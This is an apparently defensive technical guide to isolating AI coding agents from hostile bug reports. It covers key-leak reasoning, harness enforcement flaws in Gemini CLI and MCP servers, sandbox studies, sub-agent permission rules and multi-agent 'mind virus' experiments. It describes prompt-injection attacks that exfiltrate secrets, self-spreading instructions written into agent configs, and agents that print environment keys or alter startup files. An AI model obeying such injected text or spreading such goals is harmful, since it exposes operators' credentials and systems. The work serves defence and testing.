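Each sum covers the combinations of prompt and random numbers that produce the answer y. The second line follows from independence. Each answer has the same probability whatever the key is, so someone who reads the answer learns nothing about the key.

The key must be independent of P and R jointly. If a program scrambled the key with R and put the result in the prompt P, which no ordinary harness does, P and R could each look random alone but would reveal the key together.

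A sealed agent has no key to reveal, even if it follows every instruction in a hostile bug report. In Microsoft's test, by contrast, the key's safety came to depend on the model's refusal and GitHub's scanner, and both failed. If a bug report demands a key, a sealed agent may invent a plausible string, but that string is no more likely to match the real key than a blind guess. A stranger who already knows part of the key can put that part in the report and have the model repeat it, but learns nothing about the rest.

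The argument assumes, among other things, that the key is not in the prompt P, and this assumption is the easiest to break. A hook that prints the environment at the start of a session would put the key into P. So would a standing instruction file that contains the key, an error log that the maintainer pastes next to the report, or an earlier conversation in which the model read the key. Bernstein's *Environment variable isolation*, the documentation of a program that launches coding agents, lists prompts, tool calls, web requests and commit messages among the places where an inherited variable can end up.

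Even then, the answer can reveal no more about the key than the prompt does, as long as the random numbers are independent of both. If the pasted log shows only the last four characters of the key, the model can repeat only those four.

Fixed weights are not enough if the model learned the key in training, for example from a repository where someone had published it. In that case, f itself depends on S. The maintainer can rule this out by creating a new key after the model is trained and keeping it out of any later training data.

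A key also has a trivial effect on Y, because Claude Code gets no answer if the key is invalid. A stranger who sees new summaries keep appearing can infer that the maintainer has a working key, but this does not help anyone work out the key.

The proof covers only the model's text, so a program that the harness starts can still leak the key. Tenable (2026) found that when a trusted user triggered Claude Code Action on a pull request, the action would start an MCP server chosen by the pull request's author. The server had access to all the workflow's secrets, and the model did not have to call any tool, so an empty tool list would not have helped. Tenable reported this on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.78 of the action.

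### Five configurations compared

The table below applies this reasoning to the maintainer's workflow, for a Linux runner with a key in the harness's environment and no copy in the prompt or in other files. The last column covers only what the model could do with its own tools if it had the key.

| Configuration | Can the model read the key? | Could it send the key? |
|---|---|---|
| All tools, no scrubbing | Yes, with a shell command | Yes, with a shell command, web request or MCP tool |
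| Shell denied only | Before 2.1.128, yes, with Read; since then, not from the `/proc` files that Read blocks | Yes, with a web request or MCP tool |
| Scrubbed shell plus file reading | The same: not with the shell, but with Read before 2.1.128 | Yes, if the shell can reach the network |
| Web access only | No | Yes, with a web request |
| No tools | No | No |

Denying the shell and scrubbing its environment give the same result in the second column because either way the model can still read files through the harness. Since version 2.1.128, both configurations have protected the key only if Anthropic has blocked every file that exposes it.

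In the third configuration, limiting the shell's network access helps but does not always stop data from leaving. Apache Magpie allows connections only to listed addresses, but its list includes GitHub, which accepts uploads from anyone with an account.

An agent with only web access is safe as long as nothing else puts the key in its prompt. If a hook prints the key, a hostile bug report can get the model to send it out over the web immediately. With an agent that has no tools, the same mistake leaves the key in the context and possibly in the answer, where only people who read the answer can see it.

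In a GitHub workflow, however, those readers may include the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan got Claude to include credentials in its response, which the workflow posted as a pull request comment. An agent that could only read files would be exposed in the same way, because it wouldn't need a tool to send anything if the workflow posted its response.

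### Starting the harness with a clean environment

An agent can also expose keys when nobody is attacking it. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, ran four coding agents on small programming projects with their approval prompts switched off. By mistake, his test program left API keys for OpenAI, Google, Groq and DeepSeek in every agent's environment. In one run, OpenCode, using a DeepSeek model, listed its environment variables and printed all four keys.

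The project in that run came from a set in which the agent finds an expired credential next to a more powerful one. This may be why the agent looked for other credentials, though one run is not enough to tell. Dhuri planted hostile instructions in a different set of projects.

No agent used another vendor's key, and none of the four keys appeared in any request to the study's mock service. But a harness normally adds a command's output to the context it sends to the model, so the OpenAI, Google and Groq keys probably went to DeepSeek's servers unless the run ended first.

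OpenCode needed only one of those keys. If Dhuri's program had started OpenCode with only the variables it needed, the other three keys would not have been there to print. Apache Magpie's `claude-iso` wrapper starts Claude Code without inherited variables that look like credentials. Bernstein passes each agent only the variables on an allow list.

An allow list is safer than a filter that removes variables with suspicious names. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026) describes how Codex uses such a filter. Codex starts with all of the parent process's variables, a small core set or none, and by default removes any whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. It then applies the operator's exclusions and allow list, and finally adds any values the operator has set. A variable called `DATABASE_URL` would pass the default filter, even though database URLs often contain passwords. The policy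 also covers only processes that Codex starts, so a tool that runs inside Codex could still have access to the full environment.

For the sealed session described earlier, the maintainer can clean the environment with a standard Unix command. She replaces the line that disables the advisor and starts Claude Code with these three, and leaves the rest of the command as it was:

```
env -i HOME="$HOME" PATH="$PATH" \
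  ANTHROPIC_API_KEY="$ANTHROPIC_API_KEY" \
  CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_ADVISOR_TOOL=1 claude \
```

`env -i` discards the inherited environment and passes on only the variables listed after it. Her GitHub token and cloud credentials never reach Claude Code, so no hook or MCP server can inherit them from it. Some set-ups need more variables, such as those for a company's network proxy. On a shared machine, other users might briefly see the key in the process list while `env` starts, so a small launcher script that removes the unwanted variables would be better.

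An `env` entry in a settings file can put a key back into the environment. The sealed command ignores the user's and the project's settings, but if the maintainer dropped `--restricted`, she would have to check those files for keys too.

Claude Code's own API key remains in the environment. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow, with the fewest possible permissions and an alert for use from unfamiliar addresses. If that key leaks, the maintainer can cancel it without interrupting her other workflows. She could also keep the Anthropic key off the machine by using `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, a variable Anthropic documents, to send Claude Code's requests through a proxy that runs on another machine and adds the key there. Claude Code would then need only a credential that the proxy accepts, and a hook that prints every variable would expose that credential instead of the Anthropic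 key.

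## Gemini CLI, NemoClaw and AgentWorm: whether a tool restriction is enforced

A deny-all configuration works only if the harness enforces it when a tool call arrives. In April 2026, Google disclosed that Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, had not enforced part of its tool restrictions in one mode. Two other projects disclosed related faults within the next two months. Several experiments in 2026 measured what agents could still do after an operator removed some of their tools.

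### The Gemini CLI advisory

Gemini CLI lets an operator list the tools that the model may use and limit the shell to particular commands. For example, entering `run_shell_command(echo)` in the settings file should allow only the `echo` command. But in `--yolo` mode, Gemini CLI ignored the part in brackets and let the model run any command, according to OSV's copy of Google's advisory, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026).

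Gemini CLI's `--yolo` flag approves every tool call without asking, which suits workflows that run unattended. Pillar Security's *My Agentic Trust Issues* describes one that Google used to label new issues in several of its own repositories. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. The text of the issue went straight into the prompt, and the model had access to a shell. Elad Meged of Novee also reported the flaw. He demonstrated it with the settings that Google's documentation recommended for untrusted text, according to Help Net Security.

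The advisory appeared on 24 April 2026 with a severity score of 10.0 out of 10. Since version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI has applied the detailed list in `--yolo` mode too. Google warned that some workflows that relied on the old behaviour might now fail silently.

The advisory describes a danger from injected instructions only where the list permitted some use of the shell. It mentions no way to reach the shell if the operator had left it off the list, but that omission is weaker evidence than a test that looked for a bypass and found none.

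Removing tools would not have helped with a second flaw in the same advisory. In non-interactive mode, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder it ran in and loaded settings and environment variables from it. A stranger could include a file of such variables in a pull request and run code on the workflow's machine without involving the model. *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers only this flaw and notes that the code runs before the sandbox starts. It scores the flaw 10.0 on version 4.0 of the severity scale and 7.8 on the older version. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) includes a 24 June assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which recorded no exploitation.

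### Restrictions applied at the wrong point

A harness or tool server can hide a tool from the model and still run it. The MCP server `mcp-server-kubernetes`, which manages clusters of machines, had three settings meant to limit the available operations. The server applied them when a client asked for the list of tools but not when a client called one, so any client that knew a hidden tool's name could still run it. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026) calls the control "effectively cosmetic". The flaw had a severity score of 8.8, and version 3.6.0 fixed it.

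Tool names in open-source software are public, so a stranger could put one in a bug report and ask the model to call it. The call would get through only if the harness forwarded requests for tools it had never described to the model. An operator can't tell from an empty tool list whether the harness does this.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, filtered its core tools against the operator's rules before adding tools from bundled MCP servers and language servers (programs that analyse source code). A tool that the operator had explicitly denied could therefore remain available. GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026) rates the flaw medium (5.2), partly because it arose only when the operator had configured a bundled source. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.4.20.

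### Fewer tools against a hardened environment

In *Beyond Guardrails*, Silva, Carvalho and Feitosa tested whether an action that an agent's interface rules out is also impossible in the environment where the agent runs. They ran OpenClaw inside the OpenShell sandbox, using NVIDIA's reference deployment, NemoClaw, and a small local model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters.

The first of three profiles was permissive and had all the tools. The second removed selected tools for running programs, writing files and using the web, but left the environment unchanged. The third, hardened profile allowed only the administrator account to read the protected file and made the test server unreachable by the tested routes.

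The agent's task was to inspect a software repository. In the attack runs, the repository's README file also told it to read a random string, the marker, from a file outside the project and send it to a local web server. Each profile had ten attack runs and six runs without an attack. The attack runs gave these results:

| Out of ten runs | Permissive | Fewer tools | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to read the marker | 6 | 6 | 8 |
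| Obtained the marker | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Tried a network operation | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Reached the server | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sent the exact marker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Completed the real task | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The agent with fewer tools obtained the marker as often as the one with all of them, so removing the tools for running programs and using the web did nothing to protect a file that the agent could still read. Silva and colleagues don't list file reading among the removed abilities, so this doesn't show a model using a tool it had lost.

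The researchers also bypassed the agent and tried the same actions directly, three times each in every profile, for a total of 27 probes. In the profile with fewer tools, every probe succeeded, whether it was reading the marker, reaching the server or starting a new process. In the hardened profile, the probes could start a process but could not read the marker or reach the server.

*Beyond Guardrails* calls this gap cross-layer divergence. For an effect *e*, such as reading a certain file, the definition amounts to:

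```
divergence(e) = direct(e) and (unavailable(e) or denied(e))
```

Here `direct(e)` means a process in the same environment can produce the effect `e` without going through the agent. `unavailable(e)` means the agent has no tool for it, and `denied(e)` means the agent tried, a policy rejected the attempt, and the effect did not occur.

By this definition, a sealed agent on the maintainer's own laptop diverges for almost every effect. The model has no tool for reading her keys, but any program she starts, including the hooks and MCP servers described earlier, can read them. If another account owned the key file, as in the hardened profile, none of these programs could read it.

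The samples are small, so the study's 95% interval for six successes out of ten is wide, at 31% to 83%, and its upper limit for zero out of ten is about 28%. The study used one model, one file and one destination. The evidence for the hardened profile is stronger than the interval suggests, because the file permission explains the result and the direct probes confirmed it.

### Shell removal and containers in AgentWorm

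*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares removing the shell with isolating everything the agent does. It tests an attack on OpenClaw in which a message persuades the agent to save instructions in its own configuration file. The agent is meant to carry them out when it next starts and pass them on to other agents.

The test covered OpenClaw's built-in controls. One limits the shell to six commands for reading and counting, and another switches the shell off. Zhang and colleagues reported these two together because every version of the attack needed a command outside the list. A third control confines all tools, including file writing, to a Docker container that OpenClaw discards when the session ends. The final condition combined the shell restriction with the container.

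Each condition covered four models, three delivery methods and three sets of instructions, with five trials per combination, for a total of 180 trials. The figures for runs without controls come from a larger set of trials with the same models.

| Step that succeeded | No controls | Shell limited or off | Container | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the instructions | 79% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Carrying them out | 71% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
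| Passing them on | 76% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| All three | 65% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting the shell stopped the agent from carrying out the instructions, but had little effect on whether it saved them or passed them on. OpenClaw writes files with a separate tool, so the agent could change its configuration without a shell. Zhang and colleagues point out that the overall success rate of 0% is misleading, because an attack counted as successful only if all three steps worked. The danger would return if the instructions needed no shell, or if someone later switched the shell back on.

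In the container, the agent could still write to what looked like its configuration file, but the change never reached the real one. This follows from how the container works, so the trials mainly confirmed that the container was working. The result applies to lasting changes on the host and to the spread that depends on them. A secret could still leak from a container with an open network connection.

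A deny-all configuration removes file writing as well as the shell, which would have blocked the way the instructions were saved. It also removes the messaging tools, but a program that posts the model's answers in a shared channel could still pass the instructions on.

### Why approving shell commands by their text is weaker

In the AgentWorm trials, a short list of approved commands worked as well as having no shell. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found that such lists are much less reliable against commands chosen to get past them. Li tested eight coding agents, including Gemini CLI and Codex CLI but not Claude Code. All eight analyse the text of a command to decide whether to allow it, then pass the same text to a shell, which interprets it again. Li compared the agents' decisions with what the shell did and found three kinds of mismatch.

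The checker and the shell sometimes split the same input into commands differently. A flaw in a shared parsing library hid a second command from both Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. The test used Gemini CLI 0.70.0, released well after the April fix, and even an explicit, high-priority deny rule did not catch the hidden command.

The checker can also parse the command correctly but misclassify the program. Some programs for inspecting text can write files or start other programs if the command includes certain options. Of 55 test commands that used such options, the strictest checker allowed 9 and the least strict allowed 47.

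The third mismatch was specific to Codex CLI. When a command matched an allow rule, Codex CLI also switched off its read-only sandbox. On its own, the sandbox had prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases. With rules that allowed only inspection programs, 39 of the 55 commands could run outside the sandbox, so an operator who added those rules to tighten the configuration would have weakened it.

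Li then had two models issue such commands through the real products. Where the operator had configured restrictions, the commands had forbidden effects in 32 of 33 trials with one model and 24 of 33 with the other. Li mostly told the models directly what to run, so the trials show that the gaps are usable but don't measure how often an injected bug report would succeed. Li checked whether the commands changed files or launched programs, and did not test the theft of secrets.

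Li's replacement checker, ShellPlan, interprets the text once and runs exactly what it approved, without passing it to a shell. It blocked all 4,174 attack commands, but agents using it completed only 74 of 100 ordinary tasks, compared with 93 without any checker. These mismatches can't arise in a sealed agent, because it has no shell to pass text to.

### Differences between Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI

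The same gap can exist between two tools. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, ran Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in containers, all connected to the same model. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued fixed tool calls, which showed what each harness would block regardless of the model's choices. In others, the model chose its own actions, and each test was run five times.

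| Test | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool writes outside the project, approvals off | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Shell does the same | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Built-in web tool checks the address | Yes | No such tool | Yes |
| Shell reaches an internal server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model reached that server | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Model printed a secret from the environment when asked | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

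Gemini CLI had the strictest file tool, but the model still wrote the forbidden file through the shell in all five runs. In four of them, it did so after the file tool had blocked the write.

A zero in the last two rows doesn't mean the harness blocked anything. In Claude Code, the model never tried to reach the internal server. In Gemini CLI, the model masked the secret before printing it. Li and colleagues suggest that the different system prompts and tools explain why one model behaved differently in the network test, but they did not separate these causes.

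The defaults are stricter than the first two rows suggest. With approvals on, Claude Code asks before it writes outside the project, and Codex CLI uses a sandbox enforced by the operating system. In all 45 runs, sub-agents could write outside the project exactly when the agent that started them could. With approvals off, all three agents could also edit their own settings files, though the study did not check whether the programs adopted the changes.

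### Where the check must sit

*Ring-0 by Default* evaluates defences against three criteria that James Anderson set out in 1972 for a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access to a resource. Nothing may bypass the monitor, the program it controls must not be able to alter it, and it must be simple enough to verify. A rule in the prompt fails all three. A sandbox around the whole agent meets them as long as no other setting switches it off, which the Codex CLI case shows can happen.

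Under a deny-all configuration, **the harness must therefore execute no tool call, whatever the model writes and whatever mode the harness is in**, and an operator can test this. The code that executes calls should enforce the restriction, after the harness has assembled its final tool list and applied every mode and allow rule. Every call to a built-in or MCP tool must pass through this check. Tools that run on the provider's servers never reach that code, so the harness must leave them out of its request.

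### How to test a deny-all configuration

The maintainer can test her set-up on a spare machine or in a container without real keys. She needs a file outside the working folder that contains a random marker, a small web server that logs every request, and a record of which files change and which processes start. The test then has five parts:

1. **Run it with tools on.** The marker should reach the server. If it doesn't, an empty log in the later runs proves nothing.
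2. **Replace the model with a script.** The script should answer the harness with a call to every tool by name, including those missing from the tool list: shell, file reading, file writing, web, sub-agent and at least one MCP tool. In Claude Code, `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` could direct requests to such a script. She should repeat this in each permission mode she might use.
3. **Use the real model.** A made-up bug report should ask it to read the marker and send it to the server.
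4. **Try the same actions without the harness.** An ordinary program under the same user account should attempt to read the file and reach the server. If it succeeds, the deny-all configuration has not failed, but a hook or a flaw in the harness could do the same.
5. **Watch the start-up.** The working folder should contain a harmless hook and settings file that would leave a trace if the harness loaded them. Li found that Codex CLI could run a program named in a repository's configuration before the model's first turn, even in an untrusted, read-only folder.

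For each run, she should save the tool list the harness sent to the provider, every tool call that came back and the harness's response to each call. Evidence of an effect should come from the file and process records and the server log, not from a statement by the model that it read or sent something.

She can then sort the results using distinctions from *Beyond Guardrails*. Either the agent did not attempt the action, the harness explicitly denied it, it stopped for an unknown reason, or it happened. Only an explicit denial is evidence of enforcement. In the Brazilian study, the profile with fewer tools made five network attempts and none reached the server, but the researchers could not tell whether a policy had blocked them or they were malformed. If the researchers had recorded only what arrived at the server, that profile would have looked as safe as the hardened one.

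A few clean runs with a real model prove little. In two preliminary trials under the profile with fewer tools, the agent failed to read the marker both times, yet it succeeded in six of the ten later runs. If the marker gets out in none of *n* runs, the upper end of the 95% interval that both studies use (the Wilson interval) is approximately:

```
3.84 / (n + 3.84)
```

This gives 43% for five runs, 28% for ten and 3.7% for a hundred. Getting below 1% would take 381 runs, and the figure would apply only to that model and that bug report. The scripted calls are a better use of her time, because the harness should respond to the same call the same way every time. She would learn more about the harness from one confirmed denial for each tool in each mode than from hundreds of runs in which the model may never have tried to call a tool.

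## Sub-agents and other agents that still have tools

A model without a shell may still be able to start a sub-agent that has one. An operator who removes the shell, file and web tools therefore has to remove the sub-agent tool too. In Claude Code this tool is called Agent, and the asterisk rule described earlier removes it with the rest. An operator who wants to keep sub-agents has to work out which tools each one receives.

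### How a Claude Code sub-agent gets its tools

A sub-agent in Claude Code normally starts with an empty context. Suppose the maintainer's main session reads the stranger's bug report and starts a sub-agent to look for duplicates among old reports. The sub-agent receives the task the main model wrote, and sees the new report only if the main model copies it in. If the main model copies a hidden instruction from the report into the task, the sub-agent gets no indication that a stranger wrote it.

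According to Anthropic's tools reference, starting a sub-agent doesn't require approval, but Claude Code checks each call the sub-agent makes. The main model receives only the sub-agent's final result. In fork mode the sub-agent inherits the whole parent conversation, so it would read the stranger's text directly.

A sub-agent's definition can include two fields, `tools` and `disallowedTools`. Outside fork mode, they work as follows:

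| `tools` | `disallowedTools` | What the sub-agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Not set | Not set | Every tool available to sub-agents |
| Set | Not set | Only the tools listed |
| Not set | Set | Every tool the parent has, except those listed |
| Set | Set | The tools in `tools`, minus any that `disallowedTools` also names |

The default in the first row is the most permissive. If the maintainer defines a sub-agent for the duplicate search and leaves out both fields, the sub-agent can run shell commands as well as search.

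Sub-agents never receive certain tools, such as EndConversation, even if the definition lists them, but Claude Code sometimes adds SubagentHandback even if `disallowedTools` names it. An operator also can't remove all of a sub-agent's tools by filling `tools` with names that match nothing, because the Agent tool usually returns an error instead of starting the sub-agent. A separate session is the better way to run a helper model with no tools.

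A sub-agent can also have a tool that its parent lacks. On macOS and Linux, a sub-agent that lists Glob and Grep but not Bash gets those two tools even if the parent has neither. This is harmless, but it means an operator can't infer a sub-agent's tools from the parent's list.

### An example with a parent and a child

Suppose the maintainer, working on Linux, starts the main session with `--disallowedTools "Bash"`. Her duplicate finder has `tools: Read, Grep, Bash, WebFetch` and `disallowedTools: WebFetch`. The parent and child can then use these tools:

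| Tool | Parent | Child | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Yes | Yes | The child's definition lists it |
| Grep | Yes | Yes | Denying Bash restores it, and the child's definition lists it |
| Edit | Yes | No | The child's definition doesn't list it |
| WebFetch | Yes | No | The child's `disallowedTools` overrides its `tools` |
| Bash | No | No | The session's deny rule covers both |

The two settings called `disallowedTools` differ in scope. The command-line switch creates a deny rule for the session, which Claude Code applies to both the parent and the sub-agent. A deny rule in a settings file that the session loads also covers both. The field in a sub-agent's definition restricts only that sub-agent, so if the maintainer had denied Bash only there, the parent would have kept it.

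Anthropic describes this check for permission rules, and the `--tools` switch is not one. An operator who restricts the parent with `--tools` should therefore add matching deny rules or test what a sub-agent can still do.

Splitting tools between two agents doesn't make the pair safe. A parent might be able to fetch web pages but not open files, while its child can open files but not use the web. Neither could steal a key alone, but together they could, because the child can return the key in its result and the parent can put it in a web request. In terms of Meta's Rule of Two, the parent has untrusted input and outside communication, the child has access to private data, and the pair has all three.

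The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that a group of agents can have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. It cites the GTG-1002 incident, in which Anthropic's monitoring failed because the attackers had split harmful tasks among several agents.

### The subset rule

The safe rule is that **a child's permissions may only be a subset of its parent's**. A harness can enforce this by giving the child only those requested permissions that the parent also has:

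```
T(child) = T(requested) ∩ T(parent)
```

Here `T` is an agent's set of permissions, and `∩` gives the permissions that two sets share. If every sub-agent gets its permissions this way, none can do more than the first agent, so the operator has to check only the first agent's permissions. If the first agent has no permissions, all the agents below it have none either.

An agent whose only tool starts sub-agents is a useful test of the rule that a sub-agent can't have a tool its parent lacks. If the harness enforces the rule, every agent further down can only write text or start more sub-agents. If one of them can open a file, the harness isn't enforcing it.

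Comparing tool names isn't enough, because the same file tool might be confined to the project folder in the parent and unrestricted in the child. `T` also has to cover the folders, network addresses and approval mode. The *Ring-0 by Default* tests described earlier checked one such limit, the one on writing outside the project, and found it was the same for parent and child.

Assuncao (2026), in *Monotone-Narrowing Multi-Layer Tool-Capability Downgrade at the Agent-SDK Boundary*, describes a design that enforces the same principle for requests from strangers, for example by email or through a public web address. As a request passes through the system, its set of tools can shrink but never grow:

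1. The program starts with a fixed list of read-only tools and keeps only those that the operator's configuration also allows. A mistake in the configuration can therefore remove a tool but not add one.
2. A check partway through stops the request if the remaining set is empty or contains a forbidden tool.
3. Before the agent starts, the program sets the list of available tools, a deny list, a function that rejects forbidden calls, and a permission mode that doesn't allow changes.

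The design also includes tests of the exact options the program passes to the agent. These would catch the mistake of relying only on an approval list such as `--allowedTools`.

Assuncao gives no test results, and the design follows a request through one system, not from a parent agent to a sub-agent. A harness could apply the same narrowing each time it starts a sub-agent. For a deny-all configuration, the check in step 2 would have to accept an empty set, which it rejects. Rejecting it makes sense in programs where an empty list might mean "no restriction", but here the set is meant to be empty.

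### The "Mind Viruses" coding team

An agent can also reach other agents' tools by sending those agents messages. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this with teams of six coding agents in *Mind Viruses*. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if adopting it leads an agent to pass it on to others.

Five agents worked through a list of programming tasks in a shared sandbox. Each had a shell, file tools, a private memory file and a tool for messaging the others. A sixth agent could only send messages, and its system prompt gave it a belief to spread. Each agent ran for 30 turns. In one arrangement, the sixth agent could message all the others. In the second, it could message only one of them, which could then message the rest.

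Two of the beliefs, concern for the welfare of whales and of AI systems, were fairly harmless. The other two were that one country should dominate the world and that AI should dominate people. To find prompts that spread well, the researchers had another model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite the prompts, usually for nine generations, and kept the most successful versions.

At the end of a run, the five ordinary agents were warned that their context was about to be erased and had one more turn to save what mattered to them. A judge model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as having adopted the belief only if its file scored 3, which required the agent to advocate the belief rather than repeat what it had received.

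When the sixth agent could reach everyone, belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Concern for AI welfare spread with all of these models except DeepSeek, whose agents didn't write it to their memory files. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute this mainly to DeepSeek's limited capabilities. They chart the adoption rates but don't give percentages. When the sixth agent could reach only one other, adoption was low because the belief usually didn't spread beyond that other agent.

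Some agents also used their tools to serve the new goal. In the AI supremacy runs with Gemini 3 Flash, they changed a shell start-up file so the message would persist, and wrote programs to copy it into other files. In one of 20 trials, an agent used its shell to send a request to the cloud provider's internal configuration service. The sixth agent could not take any of these actions itself.

These trials don't show how much protection comes from removing an agent's tools, because the researchers report no comparison with a sixth agent that also had a shell. The sixth agent was also hostile from the start, whereas an attacker using a bug report would first have to mislead the model that reads it. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider mind viruses a real but currently limited threat. They point out that an attacker who controls one agent with a shell on a shared machine doesn't need to persuade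 the others. Persuasion matters more when the only agent an outsider can reach has few tools.

### Warnings and other defences

The researchers tested defences in a separate experiment, where agents met in pairs. Each agent had its own sandbox with full access and started every meeting with a blank context. The instruction that had to spread this time told agents to take some action, such as running an installation script from an unknown source, and to pass the instruction on.

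The first agent succeeded in 61% of its meetings. Later agents succeeded in 55% if they had saved the instruction in a file that the harness loads into the system prompt, but in only 17% if they had saved it elsewhere. An instruction to steal secrets never spread with Claude Haiku 4.5 but sometimes spread with Gemini 3 Flash.

The best defence was a short paragraph in the receiving agent's system prompt that warned about self-spreading ideas and told the agent to refuse any request to both act and pass the request on. With it in place, the instructions stopped spreading. In a test using only Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers then tried to evolve messages that would get around the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 versions, none had spread past the first recipient.

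This is less reassuring for the maintainer than it sounds, because in a few of those trials the recipient refused to pass the instruction on but still carried out the action. Refusing to pass it on is enough to stop the instruction from spreading between agents, but a stranger who wants the maintainer's keys needs only one agent to act once.

Telling agents that the messages came from a social network also lowered the rate substantially. Agents with tasks spread the instructions less than idle ones did, mostly because the tasks distracted them, since agents that had saved the instruction often failed to pass it on.

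The warning also works only if the recipient recognises an instruction. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, biased one agent towards a concept by using words with no apparent connection to it. The bias then spread through a network of six agents, weakening but not disappearing. Such a bias is very different from a command to steal a key, but a person checking the messages for suspicious instructions would have found nothing to remove.

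### When another agent reads a sealed agent's answer

An agent whose only tool is messaging is therefore not sealed, because it can ask another agent to run commands for it. A fully sealed agent can also act indirectly if an agent with tools treats its answer as instructions.

Suppose the maintainer's script passes the sealed agent's summary to an ordinary Claude Code session and asks it to fix the bug as described. If the stranger's report led the sealed agent to write that the fix starts with a certain command, the session may run that command with the maintainer's permissions.

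The earlier proof that a sealed agent's answer Y can't reveal a secret S still holds, but it says nothing about the second agent's actions. Call those actions Z, and let R₂ be the random numbers used in the second agent's run:

Z = g(Y, S, R₂)

The stranger can influence Y through the bug report. If the second agent can read S and send messages, Z may include sending S to the stranger, even though the first agent has no tools.

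The sixth agent in the coding team chose whom to contact and could keep arguing for 30 turns, while a sealed agent writes one answer and can't choose who receives it. The experiment's rates therefore don't predict how often a summary of a hostile bug report would mislead a coding agent.

The maintainer should trust the summary no more than the report. If she wouldn't let the second agent read the stranger's text while it has a shell and her keys, she shouldn't give it the summary then either. She can read the summary and write the coding task herself, or accept only answers in a fixed form, such as a label from a short list.

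## The quarantined model: reading untrusted text without tools

A sealed agent can read a stranger's text on behalf of a second agent that has tools, as long as none of its output enters the second agent's context as free text. This lets the maintainer automate work on bug reports without exposing her tools to the people who file them. A stranger can still make the sealed agent give a wrong answer, and the second agent can do less because it never sees the reports.

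### References in place of text

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a design with two models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model has tools and takes requests from the user. The quarantined model has no tools and reads anything a stranger might have written. The controller runs the tools and stores their results under names such as `$VAR1`. The quarantined model is a sealed agent, and the controller acts as a harness.

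Willison's example summarises an email. With a bug report instead, the steps would be:

1. The maintainer asks for a summary of the newest report, and the controller passes her request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model calls a tool that fetches the report. The controller stores the text as `$VAR1` without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller replaces the name with the report's text and sends it to the quarantined model.
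4. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the maintainer reads it.

A hidden instruction in the report reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools to misuse. The controller also withholds the summary from the privileged model, in case the summary repeats the instruction. Willison makes an exception when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and show it to the privileged model.

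Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that passes raw text to the privileged model removes the protection. It also depends on the user's request being safe. If the maintainer pastes part of the report into her request, the privileged model reads the stranger's text.

In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) tested a related design that replaces untrusted data with an ID and checks how the agent uses it. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while some of the data they read contains injected instructions. The design raised a combined score for completing tasks and resisting attacks from 28% with an ordinary agent to 56%, and no attack succeeded against it.

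### CaMeL: a plan made before anything is read

References don't protect the values that the quarantined model extracts. Suppose the maintainer asks her assistant to send a private crash log to her colleague Tom, whose address is in the discussion below a bug report. The privileged model has the quarantined model find the address and emails the log to whatever address it returns. A stranger who has commented in the same discussion can make the quarantined model return the stranger's own address. The privileged model then carries out its plan correctly but sends the log to the stranger.

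Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind and designed a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model first turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. For the maintainer's request, the program might look like this:

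```
thread  = fetch_discussion(812)
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Tom's email address",
                                thread, output=EmailAddress)
log     = read_file("crash.log")
send_email(to=address, attachment=log)
```

The privileged model writes all of this before any model reads the discussion, so a comment there cannot add or reorder steps. In the second step, a model without tools reads the discussion and must return its answer in a set format, here an email address.

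CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which labels every value with its source and who may read it. Anything computed from a value inherits its labels. Strangers can write in the discussion, so `thread` is untrusted, and so is `address`, which comes from it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. A policy for email might allow messages to addresses the maintainer already trusts and require her approval for any others.

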